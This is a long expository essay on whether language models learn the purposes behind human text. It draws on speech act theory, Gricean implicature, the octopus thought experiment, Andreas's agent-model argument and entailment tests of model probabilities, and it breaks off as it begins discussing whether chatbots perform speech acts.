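# What Language Models Learn About the Purposes of Language from Human Text

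## What language is used for, and how language models are trained

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from a vast amount of existing writing, most of it by people who had some reason to write. How much a model learns about those reasons, as well as the words, is an open question. It is also hard to state precisely, because a sentence's content does not determine its purpose.

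In linguistics, the pragmatic function of an utterance is what a speaker uses it to do in its context, beyond what the words literally say. The same words can have different functions. A shop assistant might say "The shop closes at six" to explain to a customer why the lights are going off, or, at five to six, to ask someone still browsing to leave. A man might say it to persuade his wife to leave the house now instead of after the film. A woman at the bread counter might say it to bargain with the baker, adding that the last six loaves will be worth nothing by morning and offering half price.

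### Words, acts and effects

The usual terms for what people do with language come from the philosopher J. L. Austin's *How To Do Things with Words* (1962), which distinguishes three acts that a speaker performs at once. A standard example is asking "Can you pass the salt?" at dinner. The locutionary act is saying those words with their ordinary meaning, which is a question about whether the hearer is able to pass the salt. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does *in* saying them, which here is making a request. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about *by* saying them, such as getting the salt or offending the hearer. "Speech act" normally means the illocutionary act, and its "force" is the kind of act it is.

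Austin had a rough test for telling an act from its effect. A speaker can warn or argue by saying "I warn you that" or "I argue that", but can't convince someone by saying "I convince you that". As Austin pointed out, we can therefore tell whether someone was arguing without knowing whether anyone was convinced. A speaker may also fail to have an intended effect, or have one without meaning to.

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) applies Austin's scheme to the output of language models. It classifies the harm a text causes as an effect, and the kind of statement that causes it as an act. People disagree about whether a model's output counts as asserting or requesting anything, but the scheme is useful for sorting measurements even if it doesn't.

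The salt question is also an indirect speech act, a request made by asking a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* notes that adding "please" at the end leaves only the request reading. Without such a marker, the speaker must intend the request and the hearer must have some feasible way of working that out. A remark about the fine weather does not become a request for salt just because the speaker meant it as one. Philosophers disagree about some cases, such as whether someone who asks if you intend to give up smoking has suggested that you should or has only revealed a hope that you will. This disagreement matters for tests of language understanding that accept only one answer.

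Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) sorts speech acts into five kinds, mainly by their point, the psychological state the speaker expresses, and what Searle called direction of fit, which is whether the words have to fit the world or the world has to be made to fit the words. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave an example of this difference. A man goes round a supermarket with his wife's shopping list while a detective follows him, writing down whatever he takes. At the door the two lists are identical, and someone who had only the two sheets of paper could not tell which was which. But suppose both lists say bacon and the man actually picked up pork chops. The detective can correct his mistake by changing the word on his list, while the shopper has to change what he buys.

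| Class | Point | Direction of fit | State expressed | Example from a shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives | Commit the speaker to something being so | Words to world | Belief | "We close at six." |
| Directives | Get the hearer to do something | World to words | Desire | "Please bring that to the till." |
| Commissives | Commit the speaker to doing something | World to words | Intention | "I'll keep it for you until Friday." |
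| Expressives | Express a feeling about something already taken as true | None | Regret, gratitude, pleasure and others | "Sorry about the wait." |
| Declarations | Make something so by saying it | Both | None | "You're fired." |

Searle counts questions as directives, since they try to get the hearer to say something.

Not all four uses of the closing time fit in the table. Requesting is a directive, and explaining is a representative with a particular job in the conversation. Persuading is missing because it names an effect, and while a transcript can show that someone argued, only the listener can show that the argument worked. Bargaining is an activity made up of many acts. An offer to buy six loaves at half price asks the baker to agree and commits the buyer if the baker does.

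A speaker may not actually have the state listed in the column of expressed states. Searle says explicitly that a man who makes a promise expresses an intention even if he has no such intention. His promise is then insincere but still counts as a promise.

### What speakers leave unsaid

Much of what people communicate appears nowhere in their words. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained how hearers recover it. People in conversation, on this account, normally follow a cooperative principle: each contributes what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. Four groups of maxims fill this in:

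- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

In an example from Grice, a driver is standing by a car that has run out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The literal meaning is only that there is a garage nearby. But the remark would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, and he can expect the driver to realise this. So the driver infers that the passer-by meant this too. Grice called such an unspoken message an implicature. The speaker can cancel it without contradicting himself, for instance by adding that the garage may have shut for the night.

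Grice stated the maxims as if the purpose of talk were the efficient exchange of information, but he immediately said this was too narrow and wanted the scheme to cover influencing what other people do. That extension is harder than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* reports the objection that conversations often take place between adversaries. For example, a defendant questioned by a prosecutor about the day of a bank robbery may reply that he took his mother to hospital that day. The court will understand him to be denying that he was at the bank, even if nobody there presumes that he is cooperating.

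The maxims also predict too many implications. "Some athletes smoke" commonly suggests that not all of them do, supposedly because a cooperative speaker would have made the stronger claim if it were true. By the same reasoning, the sentence should suggest that "*several* athletes smoke" is false, but hardly anyone uses it that way. Custom seems to explain some of what Grice attributed to reason, and custom is something that a very large sample of text might record.

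In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2025) objects to applying this framework to language models at all, because it relies on assumptions about human speakers that fit a predictive system poorly. I think the objection has more force against claims that a model's own sentence carries an implicature than against questions about whether a model can identify what a human speaker implied. Grice's definition refers to what the speaker thinks and expects the hearer to work out, and in the second case the speaker is human.

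### Purpose in longer texts

Speech acts and implicatures belong to single utterances, but purpose also shapes whole texts. A register is a variety of text tied to a situation and its purposes, such as instructions or advertising. Biber and Conrad argue in *Register, Genre, and Style* that certain words and structures are common in a register because they suit what people are doing in it. Conversation uses "I", "you" and questions more than news reporting does, because two people talking are dealing with each other directly, while a reporter is addressing nobody in particular. Within a text, Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) describes how one passage supports another, often by the effect the writer intends. In the RST site's *Relation Definitions*, Evidence increases the reader's belief in a claim, Motivation increases the desire to do something, Enablement increases the ability to do it,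 and Background helps the reader to understand. An advertisement that praises a product and then gives the address to order from uses Motivation, then Enablement. With other relations, such as cause, the writer intends only that the reader recognise the connection. A passage's rhetorical function is what it is meant to do to its reader. Even trained analysts have to infer this function, and each definition on the RST site is a judgement about what the author plausibly had in mind.

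### From text to assistant

A language model starts with none of these concepts. Its developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to reduce the sum, over all positions *t*, of

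−log *p*(token *t* | all earlier tokens).

If the next word is "six" and the model gave it a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.7. If the probability was one in a hundred, the penalty is about 4.6. The formula has no term for purpose, so a writer's purpose affects the penalty only where it helps to predict the next word.

The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as if the first came from an exam paper. Further training, collectively called post-training, turns it into an assistant.

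Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes how developers collect pairs of prompts and responses and train the model on them with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. The main change is in the text, all of which now shows an assistant responding to somebody.

Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons in which a judge, human or machine, has marked one answer to a prompt as better than another. Training makes the better answers more probable relative to the worse ones. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to predict the judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and learns from the pairs themselves. This is a real change in Austin's terms, because next-token prediction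 and supervised fine-tuning reward text for matching what somebody wrote, whereas preference optimisation rewards it for its effect on a reader, although that reader is only there to grade it. Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a fixed rule passes or fails each answer.

To find out which training stage taught a model something, researchers need copies of the model from before and after each stage. Some developers of open models now release these copies, called checkpoints. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies checkpoints from six stages, three of them before supervised fine-tuning. Comparing models that went through the stages in different orders also helps. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares OLMo 2 7B, where DPO comes before reinforcement learning, with Apertus 1.5 8B, where DPO comes after. It also includes a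 version of OLMo 3 7B that went from base model to reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning, so whatever this version gained cannot have come from imitating example answers.

### Four senses of learning a purpose

The claim that a model has learned to persuade or to request could mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

It could mean that the model recognises the purpose. For example, when told what the assistant said at five to six, the model identifies it as a request to leave. Comprehension tests measure this most directly if they keep the words fixed and vary the situation. Otherwise, a model can do well by relying on the fact that sentences beginning "Can you" are usually requests. Researchers also use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property off a model's internal activations. A successful probe shows that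 the information is there, but not that the model uses it.

A model might instead produce the form that usually goes with a purpose, such as a closing-time notice that sounds like one, or a fundraising letter with the appeal and the address in their proper places. It can do this with very little grasp of what the form is for. Evidence about form comes from comparing model and human writing in the same register, or from counting how often models and people ask a clarifying question in similar conversations.

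Choosing the purpose in order to reach a goal is more demanding. Suppose the shop's owner wants the place empty by six without offending any customers. A model that hints rather than orders to meet both aims is using a request as a means. Persuasion experiments, bargaining games and records of agents at work can help test for this ability because they have measurable outcomes. But an outcome alone is not enough, because a text can persuade people without having been chosen for that purpose. The better experiments change the goal or the listener and check whether the model adapts what it says.

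Finally, the model might have the purpose itself, and want the shop empty. Skilled word choice does not require this, since a speechwriter can select every line for its effect on voters and not care who wins. Searle's insincere promiser shows that a speaker's words do not settle whether the speaker has the purpose either. Models are harder still to judge because they can simulate a persona, a character with traits and aims of its own. A base model that continues a swindler's letter may choose exactly the words that would get the money, but this does not show that the model wants money. The most relevant evidence is whether a system pursues the goal when nobody has given it that goal, and whether it does so across different settings and even when this interferes with its assigned task. A habit left over from training could still produce much the same behavior, so studies of a model's internals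 also matter, as do arguments about what it means to want something.

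## Can purpose be learned from text alone? The theoretical arguments

A training corpus contains what people wrote but very little about why they wrote it. Some researchers conclude that a model trained only on such text cannot learn what speakers mean. Others reply that people's reasons for writing shape their words so strongly that any model that predicts the words well must learn some of the reasons.

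### The octopus on the cable

*Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by Bender and Koller (2020), makes the best-known case against learning meaning from text. It defines meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that people can use it to evoke. An intent is what a speaker is trying to achieve, such as passing on information, getting somebody to do something or being sociable. Understanding means identifying *i* given *e*. A listener first recovers the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same in every context, and then works out from the situation what the speaker wants.

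For Bender and Koller, intents concern something outside language, even if it is only a bank account or an imaginary world. They define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings. Its training data contain expressions but no intents, so they argue that it has no way to learn which expressions go with which intents. More text would not help, because it would only add more expressions.

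They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is good at statistics, and over time he learns to predict B's replies very accurately. One day he gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

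Bender and Koller allow that O could keep up small talk, since chat about one's day has a mainly social function and only needs to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O has no idea what coconuts or rope are, but B often replied "Cool idea, great job!" to messages that looked like this one, so O sends that. A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller argue that this is only because she supplies the meaning herself, as people do with anything that looks like English. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O cannot help, and the bear eats A before she can discover that she was not talking to B.

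Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's assistants would give A usable advice. This does not refute the argument outright, because developers no longer train assistants on text alone. Many models are also trained on images, and post-training uses people's judgements of answers, which carry some information about what the person asking wanted. Still, fluent models have changed the debate. *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) argues that a general-purpose network, a simple rule for reducing prediction error and a corpus of language use are enough to learn language. Lupyan also quotes Bender and Hanna, who in the same year still described models as having "neither understanding nor communicative intent".

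In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller suppose that developers train a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without any program's inputs or outputs, and then ask it to run a program. They call this request ridiculous and use it to argue that code alone does not tell a learner how to execute it. Colleagues objected that GitHub also contains unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if a human developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

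That last condition looks too strong. A model that has to predict the expected value in a unit test will do better if it can work out what the code returns, whether or not anyone told it what a unit test is. Ordinary writing similarly puts utterances next to descriptions of their purpose. Novelists write that a character was hinting, people complain that they were only asking, and a court judgment may spend pages on what a letter was meant to achieve. Bender and Koller could rightly answer that these descriptions are just more words, but they still give a learner evidence about which expressions go with which purposes.

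They also cite evidence from children, who do not learn a language from passive exposure. For example, Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Children learn language by paying attention to things together with other people. This is good evidence about children but weaker evidence about a system that reads far more than any child could hear.

### Knowing about coconuts and knowing what someone wants

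Much of the later debate has been about whether a model's words can refer to things. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that whether those words have meaning depends on one's theory of meaning. If meaning is reference, they have none. If it also includes what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly the way an expression presents the thing it refers to, then a model's representations can arguably carry some meaning. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) examines another reply to doubts about reference, which is that relations among a model's internal states may mirror relations among things in the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers evidence of this kind: researchers can map the numerical representations of words in language models onto those in vision models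 accurately enough to retrieve the matching visual concept.

None of this tells us much about purpose, and the octopus story mixes purpose with knowing what words refer to. O fails with the catapult because he doesn't know what coconuts are, but he may have a fair idea of what A is trying to do. "Cool idea, great job!" ignores her request for suggestions, but it is a normal thing to say to a friend who is showing off an invention. With the bear, too, O might recognise an urgent plea for help from the kind of reply B used to give to such messages, and still not know what to do with a stick. So the story is better evidence that O cannot serve A's purpose than that he cannot recognise it. Bender and Koller would not accept this split, because on their account an intent includes what it is about, so A's intent is to get a weapon, not just help.

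Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, turn the worry into a theorem about intended meaning. Let *M* be what the speaker means, *U* the utterance and *C* the context. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty. The uncertainty about meaning that remains once someone has the words is

H(*M* | *U*) = H(*M* | *U*, *C*) + I(*M*; *C* | *U*).

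The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains even in context, which is usually small. The second is the information that only the context can supply. The larger their sum, the lower the maximum rate at which any person or model can recover the meaning from the words alone, regardless of how they process the words or how much text they have learned from. Suppose people said "The shop closes at six" equally often to explain, to get someone to leave, to persuade and to bargain. The words would leave two bits of uncertainty, and nobody could name the right purpose from them more than a quarter of the time.

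Cheng and Cotterell tested the ceiling on Mandarin, in which speakers can omit pronouns that listeners can infer. They used about 905,000 short lines from Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of them with a missing pronoun. They trained classifiers on the internal activations of six models to identify the pronoun in each line, whether spoken or omitted. The theoretical ceiling was about 93%. A rule that copied the pronoun when it was present and guessed "I" when it was missing scored 85%, and none of the models did much better, including three that had also learned from images.

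The theorem is sound, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out reliably inferring a speaker's meaning from an isolated, ambiguous sentence. "Context" here means everything except the current utterance, including what the speakers said just before. A language model normally reads the preceding text too, and in written language that text often provides information that the surroundings provide in speech. Cheng and Cotterell leave the effect of adding context to future work, so the theorem doesn't show how much of a purpose can be recovered from a whole page.

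### Writers as hidden causes

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, grants that a model gets no direct evidence of anyone's state of mind and argues that it can infer some of it anyway. The paper makes two claims:

- C1: In predicting the next word, current models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text so far, and of other agents mentioned in it.
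- C2: These representations causally affect what the model predicts next, so they are related to the generated text as a real writer's state of mind is related to what the writer says.

C1 is about recognising a purpose, and C2 is about using it to decide what to write. A model could satisfy C1 better than C2. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports this pattern, finding that models represent communicative intent more reliably than they act on it.

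Andreas's case starts from a picture of how a corpus comes about, based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of agents as having beliefs, desires and intentions. It has three steps, in which "~" means "is drawn at random from":

(*B*, *D*) ~ *p*_agent(*B*, *D*)

*I* ~ *p*_intention(*I* | *B*, *D*)

*U* ~ *p*_utterance(*U* | *I*)

The first step is to pick a writer with beliefs *B* and desires *D*. The writer then forms an intention *I* that suits those beliefs and desires, and expresses it in an utterance *U*. For example, the shop assistant at five to six believes a customer is still browsing. She wants to go home without being rude, so she intends to get the customer to leave by mentioning the time. A corpus preserves only what she then says.

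A language model, Andreas says, is a smoothed version of the resulting distribution over utterances. Ordinary probability theory then shows why intentions matter to it. The chance of the next word, given the words so far, is

*p*(next | so far) = Σ *p*(*I* | so far) × *p*(next | *I*, so far),

where the sum runs over all the intentions that the writer might have. The first factor is a guess about the writer's intention. The second is how a writer with that intention would go on. A model does not have to calculate this sum explicitly, but one that predicted perfectly would have to give the same answers as the sum does. Beliefs work in the same way. Andreas imagines a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To continue it plausibly, a model needs some idea of what else a person who believes this would believe, even though the belief is rare and presumably false.

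But a model can learn a simpler cue instead of the intention if the cue predicts the words equally well. Andreas also concedes that some text in real corpora had no communicative intention behind it, and that systems that must find hidden variables without labels often find the wrong ones.

The same three-step picture gives a reason not to treat a model's probabilities as estimates of fact. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) uses it to separate the state of the world, what an author believes about it and what the author intends to say. If people who lose coin tosses tend not to mention it, the share of wins in their writing will be too high, and a model that correctly predicts that writing will give winning a higher probability than it has in real tosses.

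### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

Andreas illustrated C1 and C2 with a very small world of simple propositions, such as that cats are mammals, and three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even propositions that contradict each other. They write an encyclopedia together. The three types are equally common, and each article has a single author, who lists propositions at random from the ones he believes.

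Andreas generated 10,000 articles of length ten, with no information about who wrote them, and trained a small recurrent neural network to predict them. Of the new articles the trained network produced, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author. The network had learned that an article that starts out A-type usually stays that way, even though the encyclopedia as a whole contains contradictions.

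Andreas next trained a linear probe to predict the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token. The probe was right for 98% of new articles, which is the evidence for C1. To test C2, Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state from A-type articles. The network then generated A-type propositions 89% of the time and O-type propositions the rest of the time, although it hadn't been trained to respond to this kind of control.

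The 98% is probably about as high as it could be. If the two belief sets are equally large and do not overlap, and each proposition is one token, an O-type author will draw the first five propositions from a single set about one time in sixteen. Those five propositions could equally have come from an A-type or B-type author. Since a third of the authors are O-type, even the best possible guesser would be wrong about 2% of the time.

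The calculation also involves an easy problem, because authors in the toy encyclopedia differ only in which list their sentences come from, and a learner could tell them apart by keeping a tally. Real people, as Andreas points out, write to achieve particular goals and have beliefs that nobody could write down as a list of propositions. The toy authors have beliefs, but the desires and intentions in the three-step picture play no role in what they write. None of them is trying to persuade or warn anyone, and the encyclopedia has no sentences like "The shop closes at six", whose purpose depends on the situation.

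Andreas relies on other people's experiments for evidence from real text. In one, a single unit in a network trained on product reviews tracked whether the reviewer was praising or complaining. The evidence on desires comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen so that the most common answer on the internet is wrong. A model answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt. It answered 58% truthfully when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought carefully and wanted to be truthful, and fewer than 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. Neither of these prompts contained facts relevant to the questions, so the model evidently had some correct answers available that it did not give by default.

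Andreas interprets this as the model simulating an author who wants to inform. The model could also be matching register. Text that sounds like a professor wrote it tends to be followed by more of the same, and such text is more often true, so a model could improve its score without representing anyone's desire to be truthful.

Andreas does not think that the toy network is an agent. It contradicts itself from one article to the next, and the beliefs it represents belong to whichever author it is imitating. Andreas takes the same view of real models trained on the writing of people who disagree. More recent work suggests that this no longer fits the best models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin (2026) tested whether a single number inferred from a model's outputs, interpreted as its degree of belief, would predict its responses to new prompts. It did for highly capable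 models, and predictability generally rose with capability. Post-training may be part of the reason. According to the persona selection model, a base model can simulate many characters, and post-training makes one of them the default.

### What speakers leave behind if they never repeat themselves

The toy encyclopedia shows that a network can learn who is writing. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) tried to show that one can infer a fact about meaning, whether one sentence entails another, from the probabilities of texts. A sentence *x* entails a sentence *y* if *y* has to be true whenever *x* is. Their inference relies on an assumption about what speakers are trying to do.

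Someone who has just said "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I don't have a cat", which would contradict it, or "I have a cat", which is true but tells the listener nothing new. She might add "One is orange". If speakers generally follow Grice's maxims and avoid wasting words, sentences will rarely follow text that already entails them, and a good model of the text will reflect this.

To make this exact, Merrill and his co-authors assume that a speaker who knows the facts *w* and has already said *x* chooses to say *y* with probability proportional to

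exp( *i*(*y* | *x*, *w*) − *c*(*y*) ).

Here *i* is the information that *y* gives a listener who has already heard *x*, and *c* is the cost of saying *y*, which is higher for long or complicated sentences. The symbol $ stands for ending the text. It counts as a sentence with a cost of its own but no information. The test compares saying *y* after *x* with stopping after *x*. Under this model of speakers,

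log *p*(*xy*) − log *p*(*x*$) = *E*(*x*,*y*) − *c*(*y*) + *c*($).

*E*(*x*,*y*) summarises the information that *y* adds to *x* over all the situations the speaker might be in. If *x* entails *y*, then *y* adds nothing in any of them, and *E*(*x*,*y*) is zero. The difficulty is that nobody knows the costs. But every sentence entails itself, so *E*(*y*,*y*) is zero too, and putting *y* in place of *x* gives

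log *p*(*yy*) − log *p*(*y*$) = − *c*(*y*) + *c*($).

Subtracting this equation from the one before it removes the costs:

*E*(*x*,*y*) = log *p*(*xy*) − log *p*(*x*$) − log *p*(*yy*) + log *p*(*y*$).

Every term on the right is now the log probability of a text, which a language model can compute. A score near zero means that *y* is as redundant after *x* as it would be after itself, which indicates that *x* entails *y*. A higher score indicates that *y* adds something to *x*.

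Here is the calculation for *x* = "I have two cats", with invented log probabilities:

| Text | *y* = "I have a cat" | *y* = "One is orange" |
|---|---|---|
| *x*, then *y* | −12 | −8 |
| *x*, then the end | −9 | −9 |
| *y*, then *y* again | −11 | −11 |
| *y*, then the end | −8 | −8 |
| Score | −12 + 9 + 11 − 8 = 0 | −8 + 9 + 11 − 8 = 4 |

A difference of 3 in natural logarithms is a factor of about 20. In the first column, adding "I have a cat" after "I have two cats" is therefore about 20 times less likely than stopping. Saying "I have a cat" twice is also about 20 times less likely than saying it once and stopping, so the two penalties match and the score is zero. In the second column, adding "One is orange" is nearly three times as likely as stopping, while repeating it is again about 20 times less likely than stopping.

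The test worked on simple models trained on text from simulated speakers of this kind. If it also worked on human text, it would partly answer Bender and Koller, because it would recover a relation of meaning from form alone. The answer would be only partial because entailment relates sentences to each other. A model could identify that "there are two cats" entails "there is a cat" without being able to pick out a cat in a photograph.

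The proof also needed an erratum, which is described in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024). According to the erratum, the score can also be zero when *y* nearly contradicts *x*, meaning the two are rarely true together. This can happen because *E* depends on an average over situations, so the few in which *y* is true and very informative can balance the many in which it is false.

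### Why real models reverse the test

Merrill and colleagues then ran the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using standard collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The scores separated entailed pairs from other pairs better than chance, though far from perfectly. Models that were better at predicting text generally separated them better, and in a model with saved checkpoints the ability rose sharply after about a billion tokens of training. But on these collections, entailed sentences got higher scores than sentences that were not entailed, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Leaving out contradictions did not change the overall pattern, so the models gave redundant sentences higher probabilities as continuations than the theory allows.

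The reversal had exceptions. The original test worked better for sentences built with "and" or "or". For example, "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia", and the models gave the second sentence a low probability of coming after the first, as the theory predicts. Sentences about numbers also mostly followed the original pattern.

One possible explanation is that the theory is wrong about people. To check, Merrill and colleagues looked for redundant sentences in books, Wikipedia, news, restaurant reviews and answers to questions online. They used two classifiers to find runs of six sentences in which the first five entailed the sixth, then removed mistakes by hand. The share of redundant sentences ranged from 0.24% on Wikipedia to 1.88% in one of the news collections. A speaker who always avoided redundancy would produce far fewer. They estimate that there is nearly always a sentence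 of the same length that would convey at least 10 nats of information (a nat is about 1.4 bits), and such a speaker would then choose the redundant one at most about once in 20,000 times, roughly a fiftieth of the Wikipedia rate.

People had good reasons for these sentences. About 44% were repetitions, often for emphasis. A reviewer who had already complained about the lemon in his beer added that it was not an orange but a lemon. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. A Wikipedia passage argues that an extinct animal called *Glaucosaurus* was neither a therapsid nor a carnivore, and concludes that it was very likely an edaphosaur. A reader with some background knowledge could have worked this out, but the writer wanted to make sure that the reader reached the conclusion.

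Merrill and colleagues tried to build each of these motives into the model of the speaker. Speakers might repeat things because listeners sometimes miss them. If that were the only reason, the original test should work again once *x* has been repeated often enough that the listener has certainly heard it. But the original test still failed, and the reversed test worked even better with repetition. Adding blank space instead of repeated sentences gave most of the same improvement, so the extra tokens probably just gave the models more room to compute.

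A speaker who explains things does better. In the original model, the cost of a sentence is the same wherever it appears. But a conclusion is easier to take in after the reasons for it, so let the cost of *y* depend on what came before, and let Δ(*x*,*y*) be the amount by which *x* reduces it. The costs no longer cancel completely, and the four log probabilities now add up to

*E*(*x*,*y*) + Δ(*x*,*y*) − Δ(*y*,*y*).

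Suppose *x* is "The shop closes at six and it's ten past." The sentence "So it's shut" adds no information, so *E* is 0, but *x* prepares the listener for it very well. With invented values of 6 for Δ(*x*,*y*) and 1 for Δ(*y*,*y*), its score is 0 + 6 − 1 = 5. "They sell good bread" adds new information, so suppose its *E* is 4. But *x* does nothing to prepare the listener for it, so its score is 4 + 0 − 1 = 3. The entailed sentence now has the higher score, as it does in real models.

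This account has some independent support. If preparation raises the score, irrelevant material in *x* should lower it. Merrill and colleagues gave models premises such as "Olivia lives in Paris. James lives in Tokyo", followed by "Olivia lives in France", and added more and more distractors like the sentence about James. Scores fell in all the largest models but less consistently in smaller ones, which Merrill and colleagues call weak evidence. The account may also explain the exception for "or". A listener who has only heard about James has no reason to think about Olivia, so "I saw James" does little to prepare for "I saw James or Olivia". But nobody has said precisely what makes one sentence prepare for another, and without that, Δ can be adjusted to fit almost any result.

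If the explanatory speaker account is right, the reversal supports the view that text carries information about purpose. In the original theory, speakers aim only to inform without wasting words. On the explanatory account, the models would have picked up on other things people do with sentences that the theory left out, such as emphasizing a point or drawing a conclusion.

The reversal may also have nothing to do with people. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors in the models' probabilities could produce it whatever the training text was like, and that the theory may apply less well to models that have been through post-training, as some of theirs had. They already suspect that language models, which tend to copy earlier text, overestimate how likely a sentence is to appear twice in a row. The same tendency could make a model overestimate the probability of any sentence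 that reuses words from the one before it, as many entailed sentences do. The corpus count does not rule this out, because it shows only that people are redundant more often than the theory predicts, not that they are redundant often enough to make an entailed sentence more likely than an unrelated one. A more direct check would be to train a model on text from simulated speakers who explain themselves, where the true probabilities are known, and see whether the test reverses there too.

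## Whether a model's output counts as asserting, promising or requesting

Suppose a café owner sets up an AI agent to buy supplies. The agent is a language model that can send emails and use the café's bank account. A coffee merchant asks about an unpaid bill, and the agent replies, "I will pay on Friday." If a person wrote this, it would normally be a promise. The model may have learned from text what such sentences are for, but that alone does not mean the agent has promised anything.

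Philosophers have debated this question mainly for assertion, the act of stating something as true. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever sort theories of assertion into four groups, depending on whether they define it by the norms that govern it, its effects, its causes or the commitments that come with it. They suspect that these theories are modelled too closely on humans and that philosophers could find a more abstract notion that fits machines.

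In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, people keep using chatbots partly because their answers are informative often enough, so the purpose of chatbots is arguably to inform people. Second, chatbots seem to do different things with words. People accept a falsehood in a short story they asked for but call the same falsehood in an answer a "hallucination", which makes sense only if the chatbot presents some of its outputs as fact. Third, chatbots defend and explain their claims, and often withdraw a claim when a user shows that it is wrong.

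### Does a speaker need something to lose?

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an entity can assert only if it meets two requirements. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, which roughly means that they serve to convey how things are. And those it deals with must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms.

Base models fail the first requirement. They are trained to produce likely text, so continuing a conspiracy theorist's essay with a likely falsehood is consistent with their training. Models fine-tuned for correctness, or for staying close to their sources, may meet the first requirement, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that they still fail the second. As Williams and Bayne explain the view, sanctioning requires that others keep track of a speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is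 bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human feedback makes its behavior depend on people's assessments. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything, so losing credibility cannot be bad for them.

Williams and Bayne defend the last condition with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People monitor its accuracy and it responds to their monitoring, yet it does not seem to assert that the room is at 19 degrees. This shows that something is missing, but not that the missing thing is an interest in being believed. Williams and Bayne point out that the thermometer also cannot explain or defend a reading, and they think the case against counting it as asserting weakens if one imagines adding such abilities.

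### Asserting by degrees

Williams and Bayne also take seriously the objections that chatbots may not understand their words, have beliefs or intentions, keep track of what their listeners think, or be answerable to the norms of assertion. Two well-known compromises try to accommodate both sides. One treats a chatbot as a proxy, like an eight-year-old whose father sends her to the shop for flour. She says the words, but he is responsible for them. Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has nobody in the father's position. They also borrow Butlin and Viebahn's objection that a proxy who only reads out a script asserts nothing, while one who is free to interpret the other person's views makes assertions about those views, and so needs the abilities that are in doubt.

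The other compromise is that users are playing make-believe, as children do when they pretend a cardboard box is a fire engine. Williams and Bayne reply that, on this view, chatbots are no closer to being real speakers than calculators are.

Williams and Bayne think chatbots are "proto-asserters". When someone asks a toddler what she did today and she says "zoo!", it is unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She understands some of what she says and has some idea of what her listener needs. Williams and Bayne think assertion develops gradually, like walking, and that chatbots have some of its ingredients to some degree. They cite an experiment on two Llama models in which researchers found internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. Changing this activity made the models treat false statements as true, and vice versa, so it works at least somewhat like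 belief.

This explains why people have mixed intuitions about chatbots, but it is less helpful with promises. The merchant wants to know whether he can hold anyone to Friday, and being told that the output is partly a promise doesn't help him much.

### Does text teach a model about causes?

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, rejects the idea that models perform speech acts, without denying that they can have intentions. The argument has four premises:

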